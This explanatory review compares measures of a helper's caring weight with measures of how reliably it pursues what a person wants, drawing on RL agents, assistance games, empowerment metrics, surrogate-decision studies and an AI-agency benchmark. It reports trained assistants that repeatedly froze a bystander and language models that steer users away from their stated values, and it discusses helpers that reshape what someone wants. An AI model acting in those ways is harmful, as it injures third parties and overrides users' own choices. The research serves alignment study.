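Frei and colleagues found that whether people considered the stranger at all was more stable than how much they did. After four years, the correlation was 0.55 on line 4, where the choice is between altruism and competition, and 0.24 on line 3, where the choice is between being prosocial and altruistic. They infer that considering others at all is a stable tendency and that the degree depends more on the situation. Part of the difference between the correlations may have a simpler explanation. Hardly anyone has a weight near 2.33, so most people should end up close together on line 3, where small fluctuations would change their order.

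A stable score may also predict little. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the test and then play a prisoner's dilemma once with an anonymous partner, the angle correlated with cooperation at only 0.239. Tom's score with an anonymous stranger would be a poor guide to what he does for Anna, whom he has known for decades.

### Caring coefficients in artificial agents

With software, researchers can set the caring weight directly and watch what changes. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) did this with agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They gave each agent two *caring coefficients*: α₁ multiplies the agent's own reward, and α₂ multiplies the reward that others can expect to collect later, starting from the state the agent leaves the world in. When α₁ is 1,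 α₂ is the caring weight.

Two agents each had to make a box in a simple grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Making a box required wood, a hammer, and the only key to the factory. An agent lost 1 point for each step it took, and the first agent finished before the second began. When α₂ was 0, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not make its box. When α₂ was slightly above 0, the first agent put the key back on its way out. At higher values, it left the key near the door where the second agent would come in, and gave up 12 points to carry extra wood to the factory for the second agent.

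In another version, both agents moved at the same time, and the second followed a fixed routine. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues calculated where the first agent's best behaviour changes.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
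| Above 1 | Waits and lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

These thresholds follow the same rule as Tom's. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011. By letting the other go first, it gives up 8 points and saves the other 8, so the threshold is 1. Weights of 0.02 and 0.9 both lie between these thresholds, so agents with those weights behave identically in this world and an observer couldn't tell them apart.

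Putting a higher weight on one recipient can be bad for others. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden, which upsets the second agent by 20 points each time someone walks through. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the first agent goes round the garden. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, because it counts the damage the fence prevents as 10 × 20 = 200. The fence forces the third agent to take a longer route. Hänni describes a similar case with two parents who do not care about each other but care about their child as much as about themselves. Each would lose 9 units by paying half the price of a toy that brings the child 10. Both therefore want to buy it, although this leaves the family 8 units worse off in total.

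The same caring weight can also produce different behavior, depending on what it multiplies. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had an agent with a weight of 10 play with a doll and then leave it somewhere for five others. When the weight applied to the others' average prospects, the agent left the doll near most of them. When it applied only to the worst prospect among them, the agent put the doll where the one furthest away had less far to go. In a third version, the agent lost reward for making anyone worse off than at the start but gained none for making anyone better off, and it left the doll where it was. Knowing that an AI system has a caring weight of 10 is therefore not enough to tell whether it cares about helping people or only about not harming them.

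### A weight and a share of resources

People who debate whether AI systems would care about humans often use another measure, the share of its resources that a system would spend on humans. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, has framed the question in terms of small fractions of resources. This share depends on how much good each extra unit of resources does as well as on the caring weight, so a helper with a caring weight of 0.1 might spend more or less than a tenth of its resources on the recipient.

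A helper has 1,000 units to divide between itself and one recipient who has nothing. Suppose first that welfare rises in proportion to resources, at the same rate for both. Each unit given away lowers the helper's own welfare by 1 and raises the recipient's by 1, which the helper weights by w. The helper therefore gives nothing if w is below 1 and everything if w is above 1.

Suppose that welfare grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling does the same amount of good. The helper then chooses the share s to give away that maximises ln(1 − s) + w ln(s), where w is the weight it puts on the recipient's welfare and terms that do not depend on s are left out. The best share is w/(1 + w), which is 9.1 per cent when w is 0.1 and almost equal to w when w is very small.

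In a third case, the helper's welfare rises in proportion to its resources, but a single unit of resources meets all the recipient's needs and brings her 8 units of welfare. The helper gives her that unit if the weight it puts on her welfare is above 1/8. It never gives a second, because more resources would not benefit her.

| Caring weight | Proportional welfare | Logarithmic welfare | One unit is enough |
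|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 66.7% | 0.1% |

A helper that spends 0.1 per cent of its resources on the recipient could thus care twice as much about her as about itself. If its resources grew a thousandfold, that share would drop to 0.0001 per cent, even though the helper cared about her just as much and she still had all she needed.

The measures can diverge in the other direction when there are many recipients. With logarithmic welfare, a helper that puts a weight of only 0.01 on each of a hundred people gives them half of its resources in total. How much a helper gives also depends on the recipients' own wealth. A donor with a weight of 0.1 would give about 8 per cent of her wealth to someone a hundred times poorer than she is, but nothing to someone half as rich as she is.

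The share is often more useful to the recipient because it measures what she will get, but it describes only one situation. The weight can predict what the helper will do when helping takes more resources or the recipient becomes richer, provided we know how resources affect the welfare of both.

### Caring as preparing someone to manage alone

All these measures count what the helper gives up and what the recipient gains from it. The cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner thinks this approach misdescribes parental care. He proposes in *Computational Principles of Caregiving* (2024) that caring actions maximise the recipient's utility later, when she has to act on her own.

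The model has two periods. In the first, the caregiver and the recipient interact, and the caregiver's actions affect what the recipient learns. In the second, the caregiver is gone and the recipient chooses for herself. The caregiver's score is the recipient's expected utility in the second period.

Suppose Tom stays with Anna for four weeks after she leaves hospital. If he cooks and fetches everything, she enjoys 9 units a week while he is there, but she loses strength and gets only 3 a week after he leaves. If he stands by while she does the cooking, she gets 5 a week during his stay and 7 a week afterwards. Over the four weeks, doing everything for her gives her 36 units and standing by gives her 20. Kleiman-Weiner's model counts only the later weeks, so it favours standing by, at 7 a week against 3. He notes that caring for old people is more about preserving their abilities than extending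 them, and Anna's cooking is an example.

The model expresses in numbers Rivera's worry that a helper who does everything a person asks can leave her less able to act for herself. It also changes what a refusal shows about how much the helper cares. Earlier, Tom's refusal to do something easy and useful for Anna was strong evidence that he cared very little. But if he refuses to fetch her tea because walking to the kitchen is good for her, he may care a great deal. *The cognitive science of caregiving*, by Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, gives the similar example of adults who stop a child from pursuing a dangerous goal.

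Hänni's weighted sum can express the same idea if we treat a person at each moment as a separate recipient. Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver then puts a positive weight on Anna after the stay and zero weight on Anna during it. Taken literally, this is too extreme, because Tom would have to let her suffer through all four weeks for a slight improvement afterwards, and a nurse looking after a dying man who will never manage alone again could not care for him at all. It seems better to count both periods. If Tom gives them equal weight, doing everything for Anna is worth 36 + 3n over the stay and the n weeks after it, while standing by is worth 20 + 7n. Standing by is then better if she lives alone for more than four weeks.

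Kleiman-Weiner acknowledges that a caregiver cannot maximise later utility directly, and suggests approximations such as making the surroundings safer and letting the person explore without serious risk. Gopnik and colleagues describe research by Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard on more than 400 American parents of preschool children. The parents often misjudged what their child could do and how much the child would gain from trying, so they took over when they didn't need to. These parents would score badly on Kleiman-Weiner's measure, but it would be odd to say that they cared less about their children. The measure assesses the quality of care and has no term for how much the caregiver would give up to provide it.

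### Units, motives and whose idea of welfare

Every estimate of a caring weight depends on the units used to measure the recipient's welfare. Tom's choice to fit the rails shows only that w × b is greater than 4. If b is 8, his weight w is above 0.5, but if we had scored the rails at 16, we could conclude only that w is above 0.25. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since different agents may gain reward on very different scales and it is hard to know which coefficients would correct for that.

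The scoring of kind acts has the same weakness. Curry and colleagues divided the cost rating by the benefit rating and assumed that both scales had a true zero, but the scales started at 1 ("not at all"). Subtracting 1 from each rating lowers the threshold for carrying heavy bags from 0.26 to about 0.15 (0.99/6.77).

Some researchers use units other than money. In *Altruism by age and social proximity*, people chose between small changes in their own chance of survival and in someone else's. A person who would give up 5 chances in 10,000 to give the other person 8, but would not give up 6 for the same gain, has a ratio between 0.625 and 0.75. Using survival avoids the problem that a dollar means more to a poor person, but a chance of survival is still not worth the same to everyone, because survival gives a child many more years than it gives her grandfather.

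A measured weight also includes motives other than concern. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that λ captures the combined effect of social norms, reputation and direct concern for others on people's choices. Suppose Greg does not care about Anna but expects to inherit something from her, and thinks that fitting her rails will improve his prospects by 5 units. He scores 6 + 5 = 11 for the rails and 10 for staying at home, so he fits them. We would put his weight above 0.5 when it is really 0. Measurements of language models' regard for people's welfare have the same problem, since a model may make kind choices because its training rewarded them.

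Hänni calls this *instrumental caring* and describes it as a kind of contract, often unspoken, between people to treat one another as if they cared. He expects it to replace much real caring where people can make deals easily and have similar power, meaning that each gives up about as much to benefit the other. It should work less well where one party is much more powerful, and perhaps not at all between people who live at different times. We therefore learn most about a helper's concern from what it does for those who can never repay it. The social value orientation slider partly removes the prospect of repayment by making the recipient anonymous, though the researchers still see what each person chose.

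We could measure the weight perfectly and still not know whose idea of welfare the helper uses. *The Social Science of Caregiving* gives the example of an elderly father who is determined to stay in a house that may no longer be safe. A son and daughter who each put a weight of 1 on his welfare could still disagree about what to do, if the son goes by their father's safety and the daughter by what their father thinks is best for himself. Tests that use money hide this disagreement because the recipient decides how to spend the money. Tom might give up $90 so that Anna gets $100, which would put his ratio at 0.9 or higher, and then object when she spends it on moving the piano.

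## How to measure how reliably a helper pursues the recipient's desires

To predict whether her piano will be in the front room when she comes home, Anna needs to know how reliably a helper pursues what she wants, which a high caring weight would not show. Reliability depends on whether the helper tries and whether it succeeds. Alignment researchers often put trying first. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano described an AI system as *intent aligned* if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do.

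An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes. If an assistant buys Anna apples because it believes she wants apples, it is aligned even if she wanted pears, although it should also be trying to find out which she wants. Christiano left competence out of his definition because he thought correcting a system's mistakes was less urgent than getting it to try to do what the person wants, and would probably need different techniques. The definition also doesn't specify why the system tries. It might share Anna's goals or expect something in return.

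Anna has less reason to ignore competence. If Maria sets out to fetch the piano and the van breaks down, there is still no piano in the front room, just as if Maria had never tried.

A helper's success can be measured as a share of the best available result. In the weekend example, bringing back the piano scored 9 for satisfying Anna's prior desires, the highest of any option, and fitting the rails scored 2. Tom therefore achieved 2/9 of the best available result, or 22 per cent, and Maria achieved 100 per cent. Greg, who talked Anna out of wanting the piano, achieved 1/9, or 11 per cent.

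Reliability is how well a helper does across many situations, so one weekend is not enough to judge it. Suppose Tom does ten jobs for Anna. He agrees with her about seven of them and does those fully as she wants. On the other three he does what he thinks best, and achieves only 2/9, or 22 per cent, of what he could have achieved for her. His average over all ten jobs is 77 per cent. A willing helper whose van broke down on about a quarter of the jobs would have nearly the same average, but Anna would probably prefer that helper, since she could hire a better van.

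The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Anna would score selling the piano at −9. If Tom could have sold it and we measured from there, fitting the rails would cover 11 of the 18 units between the worst and best options. His score would rise to 61 per cent although he had done nothing differently.

### When asking beats guessing

A helper that wants to do what Anna wants may not know exactly what that is. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of this problem. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one in which a person and a helper act in a shared environment to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The helper has to infer it from what the person says and does.

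For example, Anna has asked for the piano to be in the front room but hasn't told Maria where. Maria thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Anna wants it by the window and a 40 per cent chance that she wants it by the fireplace. The right place is worth 9 to Anna and the wrong one 3, because she can't move the piano herself. If Maria guesses the window, the expected score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. If she rings the hospital to ask, she will wake Anna, which lowers the score by 1, but she will get the place right and score 9 − 1 = 8.

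Asking is better here, but not always. If Maria's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing loses an average of 6 × (1 − p) compared with knowing the answer. Ringing to ask loses 1, so she should ring only when p is below about 83 per cent. Tom has no such reason to ask Anna whether she would prefer the rails or the piano, because he would fit the rails whatever she answered.

This reasoning works only if the helper's uncertainty is realistic. Suppose Maria is 95 per cent confident about the window but is right only 60 per cent of the time. She expects 8.7 from guessing, so she doesn't ring, but Anna gets 6.6 on average. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why inferring someone's reward is hard. People may act against their own goals, not know what their goals are, or change them. An assistant that pursues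 a slightly wrong version of someone's reward can do serious harm.

A basic assistance game gives the person one fixed reward, so it does not distinguish prior desires from current ones. After Greg's visit, an assistant built on this model would treat Anna's new answer as further evidence about what she had wanted all along, and conclude that she had probably never wanted the piano much.

### Separate scores for alignment and capability

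In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure trying and succeeding separately. In a *delegation game*, several people, called principals, each leave all the decisions to their own agent. *Individual alignment* measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. *Individual capability* measures how well the agent satisfies its own preferences, whatever they are.

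To calculate alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first put both sets of preferences on the same scale. In their experiments, they shift each party's scores so that the average is 0, then scale them so that their squares add up to 1. They then measure the distance between the two sets, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Alignment is 1 minus half that distance. Identical preferences score 1, exactly opposite preferences score 0 and unrelated ones score about 0.29.

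An agent's capability is how far its result is from the worst one available to it, as a fraction of the distance from worst to best, given what everyone else does. An agent that always makes the best choice by its own standards scores 1.

The table applies these formulas to the three options for Anna's weekend. The last helper aims only to fulfil her desires but can't reach the neighbour, wrongly concludes that the piano has gone, and fits the rails instead.

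| Helper | Alignment with Anna | Capability | What Anna gets, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring weight 0.1 | 0.07 | 1 | 0 |
| Caring weight 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 2 |
| Caring weight 100 | 0.43 | 1 | 2 |
| Aims only at desires | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Aims only at desires, but makes a mistake | 1 | 0.22 | 2 |

Anna gets the same result from three of these helpers, but she would have to deal with them differently. Giving the last one the neighbour's new telephone number would solve the problem, but giving it to Tom would not. However much Tom cares, his alignment never rises above about 0.43, because caring more only brings his preferences closer to his own view of her welfare. Caring more can also lower his alignment. It is 0 at a weight of about 0.45, because the gaps between his scores for the three options are then proportional to Anna's but in the opposite direction.

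When several agents interact, each agent's alignment and capability may not be enough for a good overall outcome. In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion takes 3 from each on the motorway or 2 from each on the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they had taken different roads, one would have got 6 and the other 2, an average of 4.

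Sourbut and colleagues therefore add two measures for the group. *Collective alignment* is how similar the agents' preferences are. *Collective capability* is how much the agents gain by cooperating, compared with what they would get in the worst case if each acted for itself. For two cars that make no mistakes, collective capability is 0 if they average 3 and 1 if they average 4.

Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose, on average, compared with the best outcome available to them:

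loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from misalignment. It adds up each agent's shortfall in individual alignment (1 − IAᵢ), multiplied by mᵢ, the strength of its principal's preferences. The number of principals is n. The terms in square brackets are the losses from the agents' own mistakes and from their failure to cooperate. In these terms, w* is the best average the agents could reach, w₀ is the worst they could settle on if none of them made mistakes, w_ε is the worst they could settle on given the mistakes they do make, and CC is collective capability. K and r convert between scales. R allows for some agents' scores being exaggerated or understated relative to how much is at stake for their principals.

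If each car's scores match its passenger's and neither car makes mistakes, every term except the one for failing to cooperate is 0, and the limit is (1 − CC) × (4 − 3). If both cars take the motorway, CC is 0 and the passengers lose exactly 1.

Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the four measures are independent, meaning any three can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value. In the worst games, the principals lose almost everything they could, even though each agent is perfectly aligned and capable. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the damage, so a badly aligned helper may do little harm. For example, Tom and Anna might disagree strongly about a hundred options that never come up.

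To see what usually happens, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, using 25 games at each step. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate easily in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the theorem's limits became looser.

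They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations of 100 random games, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Measuring capability requires knowing what an agent could have achieved, and an observer may never see the agent do better or worse than usual. But the simulated observer could see what each outcome was worth to the agent and the principal. Nobody can look up Tom's scores, so with real helpers alignment may well be harder to estimate than capability.

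The formulas use one fixed set of preferences for each principal, so anyone applying them must choose between prior and current desires. Greg's visit scores 1 out of 9 against prior desires and 10 out of 10 against current ones.

### Counting the recipient's options

Another way to measure help avoids inferring desires. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that assistants should increase a person's ability to control her surroundings, since her goal is hard to work out when there are many possibilities. Researchers call this ability *empowerment* and usually define it by the *mutual information* between her actions and what happens later, which is how much an observer would learn about the outcome from knowing what she did.

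Suppose Anna is in her hall and is equally likely to try any of four doors. If each leads to a different room, the door she tries determines which of four outcomes occurs, and her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the doors, trying either of those leaves her in the hall, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. A helper can restore the lost half bit by moving the boxes, without knowing which room she wants to go to.

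Myers and colleagues use *effective empowerment*, which depends on what the person actually does, whereas earlier work mostly used the most control she could have if she behaved differently. The difference matters for people with settled habits. If Anna always goes to the kitchen, her effective empowerment in the hall is 0 even when the other doors aren't blocked, because an observer learns nothing from seeing which door she opens.

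Myers and colleagues prove a link between this measure and what people want. If the helper looks far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the average reward that people with different possible goals would achieve, β is how consistently they choose the better action, and e is about 2.718. An assistant that makes E large therefore guarantees that J is not too small. The proof assumes that people's possible goals cover all possible states of the world evenly and that every state is within reach.

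The guarantee is about an average over all the goals that someone in Anna's position might have, but Anna has a specific goal. Suppose she can do four things around the house. The rails would make another four safe for her, and the piano would add one. If she is equally likely to do any of the things available, the rails raise her empowerment from 2 bits to 3, and the piano raises it to log₂ 5, or about 2.3. So the assistant fits the rails, as Tom did, and secures 22 per cent of what she asked for.

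Myers and colleagues recognise that empowerment can conflict with a person's goals. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but people don't want an assistant that tries to stop them from having children. Any commitment that rules out alternatives looks like a loss of empowerment, even when the person makes it gladly.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer a partial answer. They deliberately avoid learning anyone's actual goals, because preferences change and are hard to identify. Instead they consider every goal that a person might have, take the probability V that she could achieve it, and calculate her power as

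W = log₂ Σ V^ζ

where ζ is a number above 1 that favours certainty. With ζ = 2, someone who can achieve either of two goals for sure has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who has only an even chance of achieving any of four goals has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

In this model, the person assumes that the helper will do the worst thing it has not ruled out. The helper can therefore increase the person's power by committing to respond predictably to her instructions. If Anna knows that Maria will do whichever of eight jobs she asks for, that alone gives Anna 3 bits of power. Because Maria's reliability adds to Anna's power, a helper built on this metric would have some reason to fetch the piano when asked. However, the metric gives fetching the piano no more weight than any of the other seven jobs.

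Heitzig and Potham also combine different people's power in a way that protects those who have little. A helper would never take away one person's last choice between two options in order to give someone else more options, no matter how many more. They think moderately pursuing such a metric might be safer than pursuing people's utility directly.

Experiments with simulated people give some support to training assistants with empowerment. Myers and colleagues tested their method in a grid where the assistant moves blocks out of a person's way, and in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare dishes together. With two blocks, their method ended up doing about as well as Du and colleagues' older one. With more blocks, it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant acting at random.

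In one Overcooked kitchen, the simulated cook earned an average reward of 91 with the empowerment-based assistant, 39 with an assistant that tried to infer the cook's reward, and 69 with a random one. The assistant that inferred rewards beat the random one in only one of the three kitchens, by about a point. This way of inferring rewards worked badly, so the comparison does not show that empowerment beats good inference.

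Ellis and colleagues tested the idea with people. They trained an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that is mostly right but contains one wrong assumption, which the user then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the result while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

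To find such points, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces of code had probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product would be 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

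In a study of 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to the comparison one. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. Choosing an assistant and accepting its code are direct evidence of what the programmers wanted at the time, so the study tested more than empowerment. The assistant also made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, so some programmers may have preferred it mainly because it interrupted them less.

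An assistant that empowers one person can take power from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random.

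| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count any fall in empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no real effect on bystanders might show one about half the time by chance. This makes the rates between 43 and 61 per cent hard to interpret. The 96 per cent rate is much easier to interpret. The assistants with that rate repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistants treated its movements as interference with the user's goal. Assistants of the other type already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had less to gain by freezing it.

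In another run, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there, since the user never needed to go to that corner. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, the bystander often gained, but the user collected significantly less reward.

An empowerment score measures Anna's options, not her prior or current desires, so a helper gains nothing by changing what she wants. But the score also would not reveal Greg's influence, because he closed off none of her options.

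### How well families predict patients' wishes

Medicine has the best evidence on how well people know what someone else wants. In the United States, a patient's surrogate, usually a close relative, is supposed to use *substituted judgment*, making the decision the patient would have made.

Researchers test surrogates by describing a hypothetical situation to both the surrogate and the patient while the patient can still answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake up. The patient says whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts her answer.

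*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Those whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than those appointed as next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

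A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a similar median of 71 per cent for scenarios involving cognitive impairment, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent. In one study it covers, pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes before were more accurate. In another, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, describes earlier research in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to answer that they did not know. Perhaps guided conversations help more than the ones families have by themselves, but the evidence is limited.

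Simple accuracy can also make surrogates look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke rather than no treatment. Their surrogates predicted the answer correctly in 192 cases, or 96 per cent. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always answered yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

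Statisticians use *kappa* to correct for chance agreement. It is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Chance alone would give about 95.1 per cent agreement on the drug, so kappa is (96 − 95.1)/(100 − 95.1), or about 0.18. On whether the patient would join one type of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, so the surrogates did slightly worse than chance.

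*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) tests whether a simple rule can predict a patient's wishes as accurately as surrogates can, without anyone knowing the patient personally. The rule, based on surveys of the American public, predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. Surrogates did better in these scenarios than in the 2006 review as a whole, probably because the scenarios were easier.

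So on these questions, surrogates who had known the patient for years predicted the patient's wishes no better than a rule that treats everyone alike. Any newer prediction method, including one that uses a language model, should outperform such a rule before anyone claims that its predictions reflect the individual patient.

These studies test prior desires, because the patients answered while they could still decide for themselves. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can find out what patients want once they have lost that ability. They also suspect surrogates do worse in real emergencies, when they are under stress and may not understand the medical facts.

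A surrogate who can predict a patient's wishes may still not act on them. The researchers asked surrogates what the patient would choose, not what the surrogates themselves would do. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to her preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about algorithms that predict what patients want. Most supported the idea, but five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. Many wanted surrogates to keep control over how the predictions were used. A perfect prediction of Anna's wishes would not help her much if Tom were her surrogate, because he already knows that she wants the piano.

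### Testing deployed assistants

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether AI assistants' answers leave users in charge of their own decisions. They tested 25 language models on six types of behaviour that they think support a person's agency. A language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another graded each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault on a list. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

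| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money or another common benefit | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
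| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without being given the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

A model that scores well on one behaviour may do badly on another. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1 per cent against 56.2 per cent for Meta's. When a user wanted to choose by an unusual criterion, Anthropic's models were more likely to steer her towards the conventional benefit.

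The test for value manipulation comes closest to checking what the user wanted beforehand, because she says what she values before the model replies. But each conversation ends after one reply, so the test cannot show whether the model would have changed what she valued. The tests for clarifying questions and for learning concern what the user wants now. Two other tests give a model a higher score for not doing what the user asks. For example, if she begs it to decide whether she should quit her job, it scores higher for leaving the decision to her. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would prefer models that score lower, and warn against treating the results as a ranking or as a target for developers.

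To check whether a language model can grade the replies, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the grading model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while the average person's agreement with the other people was only 0.32. The model's grades are therefore closer to the consensus than the average person's, but the consensus is weak.

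The results also go out of date quickly. Twelve of the older models scored below 10 per cent on asking clarifying questions, while the best of the newest, from the summer of 2025, scored between 62 and 81 per cent. On maintaining social boundaries, scores fell from between 89 and 94 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 per cent for its Claude 4 models. Someone who had tested an assistant for Anna and found it reliable would have to test it again after every update.

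## How to tell from behaviour which of the two is at work

Anna can see what Tom and Maria do, but not their scores. On most days they do the same things for her, such as collecting her prescriptions, so she can learn more by watching them when the situation changes. The table shows what to expect from a helper that cares about her welfare and from one that pursues what she already wanted.

| Change | Helper that cares about Anna | Helper that pursues what she wanted |
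|---|---|---|
| Helping takes more effort | Stops when its own loss outweighs its concern for her | Carries on for as long as it can |
| What she wants is worse for her | Does what it thinks is better for her | Does what she wants |
| It could change what she wants | Does so if she would be better off | Leaves her desires as they are |
| She ends its role | Stays concerned and may look for other ways to help | Stops |

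### What each test can show

Suppose Tom's caring weight for Anna is 0.7. He thinks the rails would bring her 8 units of welfare, so he will sacrifice up to 5.6 units of his own to fit them. He would do the job over a weekend, but not if he also needed Monday off and lost 6 units. If Maria aimed only at satisfying Anna's desires, she would still fetch the piano at a loss of 6 units. A real person in Maria's position would stop eventually, so it helps to look at what changes each helper's limit. Tom will put up with more if the rails would do Anna more good, and Maria will if Anna wants the piano more. Persistence alone doesn't show that a helper is devoted to Anna's wishes, because a removal man on an hourly wage would carry on too.

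The choice between the rails and the piano already separates Anna's welfare from her desires, at least as Tom sees them. For a fair test, Tom must be able to tell Anna what he knows before he acts. Otherwise he might fit the rails only because he thinks she has forgotten how slippery her bathroom is. Anna must also really want what she asks for. If she asks for her kettle without knowing that it is broken, Tom and Maria will both bring her one that works.

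We can test how a helper treats Anna's desires by giving it an hour in which it could talk her into wanting the rails. Tom would try, because she would then be safer and would not resent the rails. Greg, who counts whatever desires Anna ends up with, would try too. Maria might mention the risk of a fall, but she would not set out to change Anna's mind. A second test can tell Greg from Tom by letting the helper make only a change that does Anna no good, such as making her lose interest in her piano. Tom has no reason to do that, but Greg does if it leaves her easier to satisfy.

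How a helper responds to being taken off a task depends on why they were helping and on who ends their role. If Anna tells Maria to leave the piano alone, Maria stops, because Anna no longer wants her to move it. Tom may respect a similar instruction, but he will go on worrying and may ring Anna's doctor. Suppose instead that Maria works for a home-care agency, which assigns her to another client while Anna still wants the piano moved. If Maria was only doing her job, she forgets about it. If she had made Anna's goal her own, she tells her replacement or comes back on her day off. An instruction from Anna to stop therefore helps to distinguish Maria from Tom, while reassignment by the agency distinguishes both of them from someone who was only filling a role.

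### Raising the cost

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tests how AI models treat one another. It defines *welfare regard* as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm something that may have welfare, for that thing's own sake. This can take the form of *experience-regard*, where a model tries to improve the other's experiences, or *preference-regard*, where it tries to satisfy the other's preferences. The distinction is close to the difference between Tom and Maria, although preference-regard still counts as caring if the helper thinks that satisfied preferences are what make a life go well.

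Cassel and colleagues did not measure the two forms separately, because a model that shares resources with a stuck colleague could be showing either. They also measured only *apparent* regard, meaning behaviour that looks like concern, whatever its cause. Whether the recipients have any welfare is uncertain.

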